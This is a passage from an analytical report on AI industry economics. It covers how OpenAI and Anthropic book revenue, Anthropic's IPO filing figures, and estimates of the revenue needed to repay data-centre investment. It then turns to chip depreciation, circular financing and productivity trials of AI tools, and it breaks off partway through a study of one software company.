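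OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft differently. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue (gross booking), while OpenAI counts only its own share (net booking). That share is 20 cents in an example from Albergotti (2026), *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*.

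Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, which summarizes the Financial Times, reports that "grossing up" OpenAI's sales to match Anthropic's method gave an estimate of $40 billion for August. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* adds that investors then heard that revenue had grown by about 70% and applied that growth to the $40 billion, which gives $68 billion.

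Investors probably also counted some of the growth twice. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that OpenAI's run rate rose roughly 70% over the whole third quarter. If investors had heard this figure, they were adding a full quarter's growth to an August estimate that already included much of it.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue supports the lower figure. If its run rate reached $50 billion after growing by 70%, it was about $29 billion at the end of June. A steady rise from there to $50 billion averages about $40 billion a year, or $10 billion for the quarter, which matches the revenue figure OpenAI gave investors. A steady rise to $70 billion would have produced more than $12 billion.

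The press accounts disagree about who made the mistake. Reuters reports that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure at an earlier investor event, while Hindustan Times attributes the calculation to investors.

OpenAI's run rate, like Anthropic's, has been far above its annual revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025* quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer as putting the run rate above $20 billion in 2025, when OpenAI booked $13.07 billion in revenue. Companies differ in how they calculate a run rate. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, according to OnlyCFO, a finance newsletter.

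The companies' different ways of booking revenue also affect comparisons between them. Albergotti's source estimated in April that gross booking would add as much as $8 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue, or $2 billion a quarter. Anthropic led by about $7 billion in the third quarter, so that adjustment would narrow the lead but not close it, although OpenAI's partner sales may have grown since April.

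Moving Anthropic to net booking would have a smaller effect. Reuters calculates that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and that these sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. On those figures, the change would lower its revenue by about 8%.

### Why Anthropic lost $80.7 billion

Anthropic's first-half net loss was five times its revenue, but nearly all of it came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes. The same kind of charge nearly doubled the loss of Tarn, the invented company.

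Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and an investor lends it $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $250 billion, the note is worth about $2.5 billion, and the company records the extra $1.5 billion as a loss. If the investor converts the note into shares, the company never pays out that money. Its other shareholders then own a smaller part of a more valuable company, which is a real cost to them but is unrelated to the cost of running AI models.

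According to Sacra, Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss. Anthropic recorded charges of the same kind of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. These losses grew because investors valued the company more highly, so they are not evidence that its products are worthless.

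Some reports got this wrong. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), written from press accounts of a draft, correctly excludes the revaluation but calls computing "the culprit" for the $8.7 billion it calculates is left. Computing is an operating cost, and Anthropic's entire operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million.

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports a net loss of $80,748 million and revaluations of $72,388 million. Subtracting the revaluations and the operating loss from the net loss leaves about $7.7 billion. This remainder comes from non-operating items such as interest, tax or other financing charges, so it can't be the cost of computing.

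Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over those six months, and OnlyCFO calculates that $3.4 billion remained after capital expenditure. Anthropic also paid staff $2.2 billion in shares, but that remainder would still be positive if it had paid them in cash instead. Freedom Bunker is therefore wrong to describe the $8.7 billion as an underlying "burn" of more than $17 billion a year.

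The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. He concludes that the company is profitable for the purposes that matter most. "Roughly breaking even" may be fairer, since The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and a loss of $567 million for the third.

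Anthropic would have made an operating profit in the third quarter without a charge of about $2 billion for matching charitable donations. Its operating loss over the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, or less than 4% of revenue. In 2025, according to the draft figures Peck cited, its operating loss was nearly twice its revenue.

### What the computing was for

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks this spending down by use.

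| Use of computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| **Total** | **$2.33 billion** | **$8.95 billion** |

The total and the cost of serving customers come from the filing, while Tom's Hardware estimated the other two rows. At least two thirds of the 2026 bill went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Customers' use accounted for at most 27%, down from 44% a year earlier.

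A company that uses most of its computing to develop better models is in a different position from one that loses money on every query. Anthropic could cut its spending on development immediately and still serve its existing customers, at least until a rival offered them something better.

The split depends partly on Anthropic's own judgement, because it runs its computing as one pool shared by all kinds of work and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. If $1 billion of the computing it counts as research had served customers, its gross margin would be 79% instead of 85%. Subtracting the cost of all computing, including training, from first-half revenue would still leave 45% of that revenue. A year earlier, the computing bill was twice the revenue.

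A shortage of computing capacity may also have made these figures look better. Anthropic states in the filing that demand for its models consistently exceeds the computing it has. Scarce capacity keeps machines busy and reduces the need to cut prices, so costs per dollar of revenue could rise when more hardware arrives.

The third quarter already shows signs of this. Sacra reports that computing cost $9.86 billion, more than in the whole of the first half, and that revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of short-term capacity, for which it had to pay higher prices.

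### What an 85% gross margin leaves out

Anthropic's cost of serving customers was 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026, which gives a gross margin of 85%, up from 12% a year earlier. Before Anthropic published its filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) had estimated a margin of about 44% for the second quarter.

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* presents the margin as an answer to the industry's critics. It is good evidence against one claim, that laboratories sell their models for less than it costs to run them. Some heavy users on flat-rate subscriptions may still cost Anthropic more than they pay, but subscriptions brought in only 21% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and most customers pay for what they use.

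However, the gross margin leaves out a lot of costs. The table shows roughly what happened to each $100 of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. The research and development figure is inferred from OnlyCFO's calculation that moving half of that spending into the cost of revenue would lower the gross margin to about 55.5%.

| Out of each $100 of revenue | |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $15 |
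| Partner fees and marketing | $19 |
| Research and development | about $60 |
| Everything else | about $10 |
| **Operating loss** | **about $4** |

Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft partner fees for selling Claude through their cloud services. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts these fees as a marketing expense, so they don't affect its gross margin. Subtracting them and the rest of marketing lowers the share of revenue Anthropic keeps from 85% to 66%.

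Gross booking itself makes a smaller difference. Suppose a customer pays $100 through Amazon, Amazon keeps $16 and serving the model costs $15. Gross booking, which is Anthropic's method, gives revenue of $100 and a gross margin of 85%. Net booking gives revenue of $84, which is 16% lower, and a gross margin of 82%. Under either method, Anthropic has $69 left after Amazon's share and serving costs.

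Anthropic's costs depend partly on deals with Amazon and Google, which own shares in it, rent it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. If either sold Anthropic computing power below cost, the subsidy would raise the margin in Anthropic's accounts. Nothing in the filing suggests that either does, and the concern is much weaker than the one about DeepMind's internal prices, because Anthropic's revenue comes mainly from outside customers.

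Baker worries that a few AI companies funded by venture capital provide most of the laboratories' revenue. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the year to September, and that together they provided 74% of its revenue. The five largest customers provided 21% in the third quarter. This is a broader base than Baker feared, although the figures don't show how many of these customers are investor-funded AI companies.

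Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its rules provided 5–7% of revenue. OnlyCFO believes these are mainly companies that use Claude's output to train rival models. If so, some of Anthropic's revenue comes from companies whose competing models could push down its future prices.

Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Customers kept that money while using models at least as good, so this is a small example of revenue falling without any loss of usefulness.

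### Does each model pay for itself?

Leaving research and development out of the gross margin makes sense if a model is like a factory, which a company builds once and then uses for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made roughly this argument in interviews, suggesting that we judge each model as if it were a separate business.

Suppose a laboratory spends 100 on training a model in the first year. In the second year the model earns 200 after the cost of serving customers, which is twice what it cost to train. But in that year the laboratory spends 1,000 on the next model, which earns 2,000 in the third year, while the laboratory spends 10,000 on a still larger one.

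| Year | Earned by the current model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 |

Every model that customers have used was profitable, yet the company's annual loss grows from 100 to 8,000 in two years. In general, if a model earns *r* times its cost and the next model costs *g* times as much, the company's profit for the year is (*r* − *g*) times the cost of the current model. This is a loss whenever *g* is larger than *r*, however profitable each model is. If the second model had cost 150 instead of 1,000, the company would have made 50 in the second year.

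This is a sound reply to anyone who infers from a laboratory's losses that its models aren't worth what they cost. But by the end of the third year, the laboratory has spent 11,100, 10,000 of it on a model that has yet to earn anything, so the record of profitable models covers only about a tenth of the spending. If the last model earns 20,000, the series makes 11,100, and if nobody buys it, the series loses 8,900. Profits on past models can show that those models were useful enough to pay for themselves, but not that the next one will be.

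The argument also depends on how long a model brings in revenue. Anthropic states in its filing, as quoted by OnlyCFO, that model versions released in the six months to 30 September 2026 accounted for over 80% of third-quarter revenue. If the company had to replace its models every six months, its spending on training them would look a lot like a running cost.

The filing allows a rough test of whether such short-lived models can repay their costs. Models released between April and September brought in at least 80% of third-quarter revenue, or $13.6 billion. If Anthropic kept 66% of that after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, as it did in the first half of the year, these models contributed about $9 billion in three months. That would cover nearly all of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half, which was about $9.7 billion including salaries and failed experiments.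 Most of these models will continue to bring in revenue for a while.

The test favors Anthropic in some ways, because the third quarter's costs were higher, some of the research behind these models took place in 2025, and a new "version" may reuse much of an older model whose training Anthropic had already paid for. But it also counts against Anthropic some first-half research for models that customers haven't seen yet. Amodei's premise that each generation repays its cost looks plausible for Anthropic in 2026, even if its models have very short lives.

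The 80% figure is stronger evidence against a common extension of the argument, that a laboratory could become very profitable at any time by stopping training of new models. Customers who leave an old Claude model for a better new one might have stayed if nothing better existed, but a laboratory that stopped training would still face rivals that continued. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task.

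Zvi believes Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because users disliked some of its releases and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a laboratory's growth can suffer quickly when users are disappointed by its models or impressed by a rival's. A laboratory that stopped training could probably collect large profits for some months, but few of its customers would have a reason to stay for years. Some of the $60 of every $100 that Anthropic spends on research and development is therefore a cost of keeping its present revenue, though the accounts do not show how much.

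Amodei's example also describes Anthropic in 2025 better than in 2026. In the example, spending on the next model always exceeds what the current one earns. Anthropic's accounts show research and development spending growing about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 while revenue grew fourteenfold, so the operating loss nearly vanished. Anthropic's compute commitments could bring the earlier pattern back.

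OpenAI could use the same defence, but outsiders can't test it. A loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion would be unremarkable for a laboratory that was training a far larger model and making a good margin on its present one, but it could also come from serving a billion free users at a loss. If the main cause is training, OpenAI could reduce its losses by slowing its training. If the main cause is free use, it would need to show more advertising, persuade more people to pay or find cheaper ways to serve free users.

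## Estimates of the revenue needed to repay the investment

The laboratories rent most of their computing capacity, so their accounts show little of what it cost to build. The hyperscalers pay for most of the construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects what they have told investors about their capital expenditure for 2026.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
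|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **over $640 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) forecasts spending of close to $1 trillion in 2027. Most of the money buys data centres and chips, though some goes on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

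Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can no longer pay for this investment out of what their businesses bring in. Together they had $36.4 billion left after capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Microsoft, the fourth company, still had $18.6 billion left.

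The laboratories have made commitments of a similar size. Mint (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. About half is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. If Anthropic kept earning $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, as it did in the third quarter, it would need about $180 billion of revenue a year. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion.

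Adding these commitments to the hyperscalers' spending would count the same investment twice. When Amazon builds a data centre and Anthropic agrees to rent it, Amazon's capital expenditure and Anthropic's commitment pay for the same building.

### From Nvidia's sales to $1.5 trillion

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, produced the best-known estimate of how much revenue all this requires. He starts with Nvidia, the main seller of the processors (GPUs) that run AI models. His method in Cahn (2024), in *AI’s $600B Question*, has three steps:

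1. Take Nvidia's forecast sales to data centres at a yearly rate. His total implies about $150 billion.
2. Double that to $300 billion, because chips are only half the cost of a data centre. The other half covers buildings, energy, backup generators and so on.
3. Double it again to $600 billion, because the business that buys the computing needs a gross margin of 50%, so it has to sell its product for twice what the computing costs.

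The result is the revenue that one year's worth of chips must bring in over their lifetime, but many people mistake it for a yearly requirement. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, for example, describes the $600 billion as annual revenue.

If spending stayed the same every year, the revenue needed each year would equal the lifetime revenue needed from one year's equipment. With chips that last five years, five generations of equipment would be in use at once, each earning a fifth of its lifetime revenue that year. But spending has grown so fast that the older generations are small compared with the newest.

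| Estimate | Nvidia's yearly sales (implied) | Lifetime revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1,500 billion |

The last row comes from Cahn's *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026). The four estimates add up to the roughly $3 trillion that he says the industry must eventually earn on everything it has built since ChatGPT. If each is spread over five years, they total about $630 billion a year. That is well below $1.5 trillion, but nearly six times the $110 billion that Azhar estimated customers spent in the year to June 2026.

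Cahn has multiplied Nvidia's sales by four every time, so the whole increase comes from those sales. But the two doublings that make up the multiple have changed in meaning. In *AI's $200B Question* (Cahn, 2023), the first doubling covered only energy, and the second included no margin for the cloud company that owns the chips. By 2026, the first covered all capital expenditure apart from chips, and the second was a 50% margin shared by the cloud company and the AI company, which works out at about 29% each. If each company needed a 50% margin, the revenue required for 2026 would be $3 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion.

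Figures from Goldman Sachs suggest that the first doubling is now slightly too low. The bank assumes that an Nvidia chip and its share of the server cost $80,500. Its assumptions about electricity use and construction add about $63,000 per chip for the building and power supply. It also assumes that Nvidia receives 75% of spending on computing hardware. If rival chips need similar buildings, the total cost is about 2.4 times Nvidia's sales. Cahn also expects the doubling to be too low, because memory has become much more expensive and companies are buying more chips from Nvidia's competitors. His cross-check avoids this problem because it starts from the hyperscalers' expected data-centre spending of $750 billion. Doubling that also gives $1.5 trillion.

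### What the planned spending requires by 2030

Cahn treats a dollar of revenue in five years as equal to a dollar today, although investors value the later dollar less because they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) accounts for this with a discounted cash flow model, which reduces the value of later revenue. It takes the spending of six companies (the four hyperscalers, Oracle and SpaceX) as given and calculates how much revenue would repay it.

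They estimate that the six have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. To justify that spending, the companies would need another $2.4–3.8 trillion of AI revenue over the next six years. Forecasts put their spending at $5.7 trillion between 2026 and 2030, which would raise the AI revenue needed to $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years. Even $13.1 trillion is about as much as these companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

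The lower figure is the revenue at which investors would break even after their cost of capital. The higher one requires AI to be as profitable as the companies' existing businesses, and it counts only the AI revenue that they have explicitly disclosed. Advertising and cloud computing are unusually profitable, so AI revenue could fall far short of $18.7 trillion and AI could still be a reasonable investment.

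Most of the $5.7 trillion also remains unspent. If AI revenue disappoints, the companies can cancel projects they haven't yet contracted for, which would reduce the revenue they need. The estimate of $2.4–3.8 trillion is therefore a better guide to the financial trouble they already face.

AI revenue is much harder to measure than AI spending. Companies seldom disclose what they earn from AI, so Bernstein and Cummings have to estimate how much of the growth in, for example, Meta's advertising comes from it. Some of the benefit may never appear as new revenue because, as *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out, hyperscalers invest partly to avoid losing existing customers. That can be a good reason to spend, but the paper adds that such spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little.

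Other analysts have reached similar totals. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, by the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), discusses a comparison of estimates by Callum Williams of the Economist, who had published his own analysis in July 2026. According to these estimates, companies would need $2.4–3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030, which Bernstein and Cummings put at five to six times present revenue.

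That ratio implies present revenue of around $500 billion a year. But their September analysis implies that the six companies will make about $180 billion from AI in 2026, and that this revenue would have to grow 13- to 17-fold. The October ratio is presumably based on a much broader definition of AI revenue.

Revenue would have to grow by 50–57% a year until 2030 under the broader definition, or roughly double every year under the narrower one. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by nearly half in a single quarter of 2026, so either rate is possible for a while. Sustaining either for four years from a starting point already in the hundreds of billions would be extraordinary.

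Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) reports an earlier estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. Okaz's *30 تريليوناً.. تختبر وعود الذكاء* gives an unattributed estimate that the American industry would need $3.55 trillion a year by 2032 to earn a 10% return. Agreement between such estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they probably rely on much the same spending plans and would all change if the companies changed those plans.

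Bernstein and Cummings also answer people who point out that Amazon and Uber lost money for years before they succeeded. In 2025, Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue, more than double Uber's ratio in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. The comparison is already out of date for Anthropic, whose operating loss fell below 4 cents per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but it still fits OpenAI fairly well.

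### Payback on one data centre

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a simple test for whether an investment is on course to pay for itself. Each year's revenue should cover the running costs, a return on the money invested, and the capital expenditure divided by the life of the equipment. Estimates of the revenue needed therefore depend on how long the chips last.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, at $35–60 billion. Running it costs about $1 billion a year. Suppose one costs $50 billion to build. Bernstein and Cummings assume that 60% of AI spending goes on equipment and 40% on buildings that last 39 years, so the equipment costs $30 billion and the buildings $20 billion. Suppose also that investors want a 10% return, and that the owner rents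 the whole data centre to a laboratory that needs a 50% margin. The laboratory's customers must then pay twice the rent.

The owner can recover a cost of C over L years, with a yearly return of r, through equal yearly payments of C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L), the same formula used for mortgage payments. For $30 billion of equipment and a 10% return, the payments are $12.1 billion a year over three years or $6.9 billion a year over six.

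| $ billion a year | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the cost of equipment | 12.1 | 6.9 |
| Recovering the cost of buildings | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Running costs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Rent needed** | **15.1** | **9.9** |
| **What customers must pay the laboratory** | **about 30** | **about 20** |

Doubling the life of the chips cuts the required revenue by a third. Few other assumptions matter as much. If investors wanted a 15% return instead of 10%, the six-year figure would rise by only about $4 billion.

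If all of the roughly $730 billion of planned spending in 2026 went on data centres like this one, customers would have to pay about $440 billion a year if the chips last three years, or $290 billion if they last six. That $150 billion difference is more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, even at their third-quarter rate.

Some estimates are far more optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calculates that a data centre pays for itself in about a year at current on-demand prices. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can bring in $100 billion a year when customers pay for what they use. If either estimate held for the whole industry, even chips that lasted only three years would be an excellent investment.

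On-demand prices are a poor guide to what a whole data centre can earn, though. They apply to computing that customers can stop renting at any time, and customers who sign long contracts usually pay less. An owner also can't count on renting out every machine at the on-demand price, especially when so many others are building data centres.

The estimate of $100 billion is plausible for computing that serves paying customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $6.84 for each dollar it spent on serving them, which comes to $68–103 billion per gigawatt at the rents in the table. But Anthropic uses most of its computing for research and training. In the third quarter, it took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on all computing, slightly less than the $2 this example requires. It roughly broke even at that level, so the assumed margin is at least realistic.

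### How quickly chips lose value

Hyperscalers mostly expect their equipment to last five or six years, which critics think is too long. Dubach calculates the yearly depreciation on $690 billion of capital expenditure as $115 billion if the equipment lasts six years and $140 billion if it lasts five. If it lasts three, the figure would be $230 billion. A company that assumes too long a life reports higher profits now and larger losses later, but the assumption doesn't change how much cash it has already paid for the chips.

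Chips can keep working long after they stop earning a good return. In 2024, Cahn expected Nvidia's B100 to perform 2.5 times as well as the earlier H100 for 25% more money. That is twice the performance per dollar, so the owner of an H100 might have to halve its rental price to compete. The owner would probably keep renting it out, because the purchase price is already spent and running costs are low, but might never recover the original investment. The economist Servaas Storm warns in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking that GPUs and servers could become economically obsolete within two or three years.

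Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, takes nearly the opposite view. According to an unofficial summary of an interview with him on the site 2ooks, Patel argues that H100s are worth more now than three years ago because better models produce more valuable output on the same chip. He had seen customers agree to rent H100s for two or three years at $2.40 an hour, compared with a cost of $1.40 an hour over five years. At those rates, a three-year contract would bring in slightly more than the full five-year cost, so the owner could recover that cost even if the chip were worthless afterward. A two-year contract would recover only about 70% of it.

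His argument and Cahn's are compatible, because old chips keep their value while computing is scarce. Anthropic had to pay higher prices for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so scarcity hadn't ended by then. But the hyperscalers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to end it, and once they do, old chips will have to compete with newer ones on price. Six years therefore seems reasonable for chips rented to solvent customers on long contracts, but optimistic for those that owners will have to rent out again in 2029.

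If better chips halve the cost of computing, old chips lose value and their owners lose money, but AI users can get more for the same price. Cahn wrote in 2024 that cheaper computing would help start-ups and that the harm would fall mainly on investors.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some AI revenue comes from circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then uses the money to buy the supplier's products.

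Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in Tarn, the invented laboratory. Tarn also earns $4 billion from its own customers and spends all $14 billion renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company then reports $14 billion of AI revenue and Tarn reports $4 billion. These add up to $18 billion, but outside customers have paid only $4 billion. The cloud company's $10 billion counts as both investment in AI and revenue from AI.

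None of this is necessarily dishonest. The cloud company gets shares in Tarn for its money, and suppliers in many industries help their customers pay. The arrangement works out well if Tarn eventually earns enough from its own customers to cover its bills. If Tarn fails, the cloud company loses a customer and the value of its shares at once. Bernstein and Cummings see the same danger for the real hyperscalers if cheap open-weight models take business from OpenAI and Anthropic.

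Such arrangements are common. Mint notes that some of Anthropic's main computing suppliers are, or will be, investors in it. Chipmakers have also begun to help hyperscalers raise money. Finance.ua reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

This inflates revenue to different degrees at the two laboratories. Anthropic's operations produced cash in the first half of 2026, so its customers' payments covered its computing bills. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and adjusted costs of about $21 billion, so about half of the money it needed had to come from sources other than sales. The circular share is smaller than half, because only some of OpenAI's investors are also its suppliers.

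The Business Times reports that Microsoft and Amazon, the only hyperscalers that disclose AI revenue, together earn $60–70 billion a year from AI, compared with about $400 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Some of that revenue comes from laboratories in which they own shares. Bernstein and Cummings note that excluding such revenue would raise the amount the companies still have to earn. Revenue from these laboratories is also weak evidence that people find the models useful, since a laboratory can spend its investors' money on computing before anyone has paid for the resulting models.

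### Profits that arrive too late

The hyperscalers expect their investment to pay off soon. In *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, Fernholz (2026) cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who observes that all four forecast a sharp rise in free cash flow in 2028. If that rise doesn't come, their shareholders will have a serious problem.

A revenue shortfall would be much weaker evidence about the models' usefulness than about the investment. In the data-centre example, revenue of $20 billion a year makes the investment worthwhile if the chips last six years and ruinous if they last three, but customers get the same service either way. Bain's forecast for 2030 implies revenue of $1.2 trillion, which is $800 billion less than investors would need but about eleven times what Azhar estimates customers spent in the year to June 2026.

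Even transformative AI could earn too little to repay the investment. If AI did all knowledge work at 3% of present wages, it would earn $900 billion a year, well under half of the $2.4–3.0 trillion that companies are estimated to need by 2030. Higher prices or demand for new kinds of work would have to make up the rest.

The people who make these estimates mostly don't treat them as a judgment on the technology. In 2024, Cahn called AI revenue "a proxy for end-user value" but predicted in the same essay that AI would create a huge amount of economic value. In *AI in 2026* (2025), he expected data-centre delays and faster adoption by users in the same year.

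Cummings thinks AI is in a financial bubble but expects it to make trillions of dollars in profits eventually, just not on the "super-accelerated timeline" that the investments depend on.

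## Trials and surveys of people and firms that use AI

Researchers can test whether AI is useful without looking at its revenue, by comparing what people achieve with and without it. Much of this research is about programming, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. The early studies mostly found moderate gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarizes three field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant. In *Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, those with an assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least experienced agents gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

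### Programmers who were slower with AI

By contrast, a trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, summarizes the trial in a later update. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers had forecast that AI would make them 20–24% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

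These developers knew their projects very well. One of them, Domenic, worked on jsdom, which tries to reproduce most of a web browser in JavaScript. An expert on a project like that may need less time to make a change than to explain it to a model and check the result. The trial is therefore weak evidence about beginners or new projects, and the tools it tested are now old. But it showed that people can be badly wrong about whether AI saves them time, which is a reason to distrust surveys that rely on their estimates.

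METR began another trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new developers. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers ran AI agents (programs in which a model works through a task by itself) while doing something else, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

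A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each, which saves 38 of the 100 hours. If the developer submits only the first six tasks to the trial, the measured saving will be 10% instead of 38%.

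METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and trials in which each developer works entirely with AI or entirely without it. Some developers gave up paid work to keep using AI, which is evidence that they value it. This doesn't prove that AI makes them faster, because the developers in the original trial also expected a speed-up and didn't get one. AI can be worth having because it makes work less tiring, even if it saves no time.

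In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

### Trials in other kinds of work

Newer trials outside ordinary programming have had very mixed results. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem and let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant. AI improved performance at every level of education, and less educated people gained much more. Education still made a difference in a follow-up exercise without AI. But a single online task leaves out much of what makes a job hard, such as finding out what the problem is.

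*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analysed how AI affected sales in seven randomised experiments that a large online retail platform ran in 2023 and 2024, some with tens of millions of users. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by up to 16.3%. AI improvements to search and product descriptions raised them by about 2–3%, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. Return rates didn't rise. Together, the four uses that raised sales added about $5 per consumer a year.

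The chatbot's effect was large partly because consumers had no live help before it, so a human assistant might have raised sales too. Some of the extra sales may have come from rival shops, which would make AI more valuable to the platform than to the economy. Two of the researchers had worked as consultants for the platform, and a third was its employee. But the experiments measured real purchases, and they used models that are now more than two years old. An extra $5 a year from each of 100 million consumers would add $500 million in annual sales, which is a good reason to buy AI but would hardly transform retail.

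*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a much smaller test, in which four experienced engineers worked on tasks from real projects at AKE Technologies. They finished 14 of 21 tasks without AI, but only 4 of 21 with an agent that ran on the company's own computers. The agent had no access to the virtual workstation in which the engineers tested their robots, and it was poor at spatial reasoning. Results improved on the second day, after the researchers had redesigned the agent and the engineers had practised with it. A test with four people is weak evidence about the best frontier models, but it shows that an agent can waste an expert's time when it lacks the information a job requires.

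### A company that doubled its output

Trials seldom last long enough to show how a company adapts to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check, and merging it adds them to the shared code. The company let developers use as much AI as they liked.

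By April 2026, each active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up 2.09-fold from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who submitted nothing, rose 2.31-fold.

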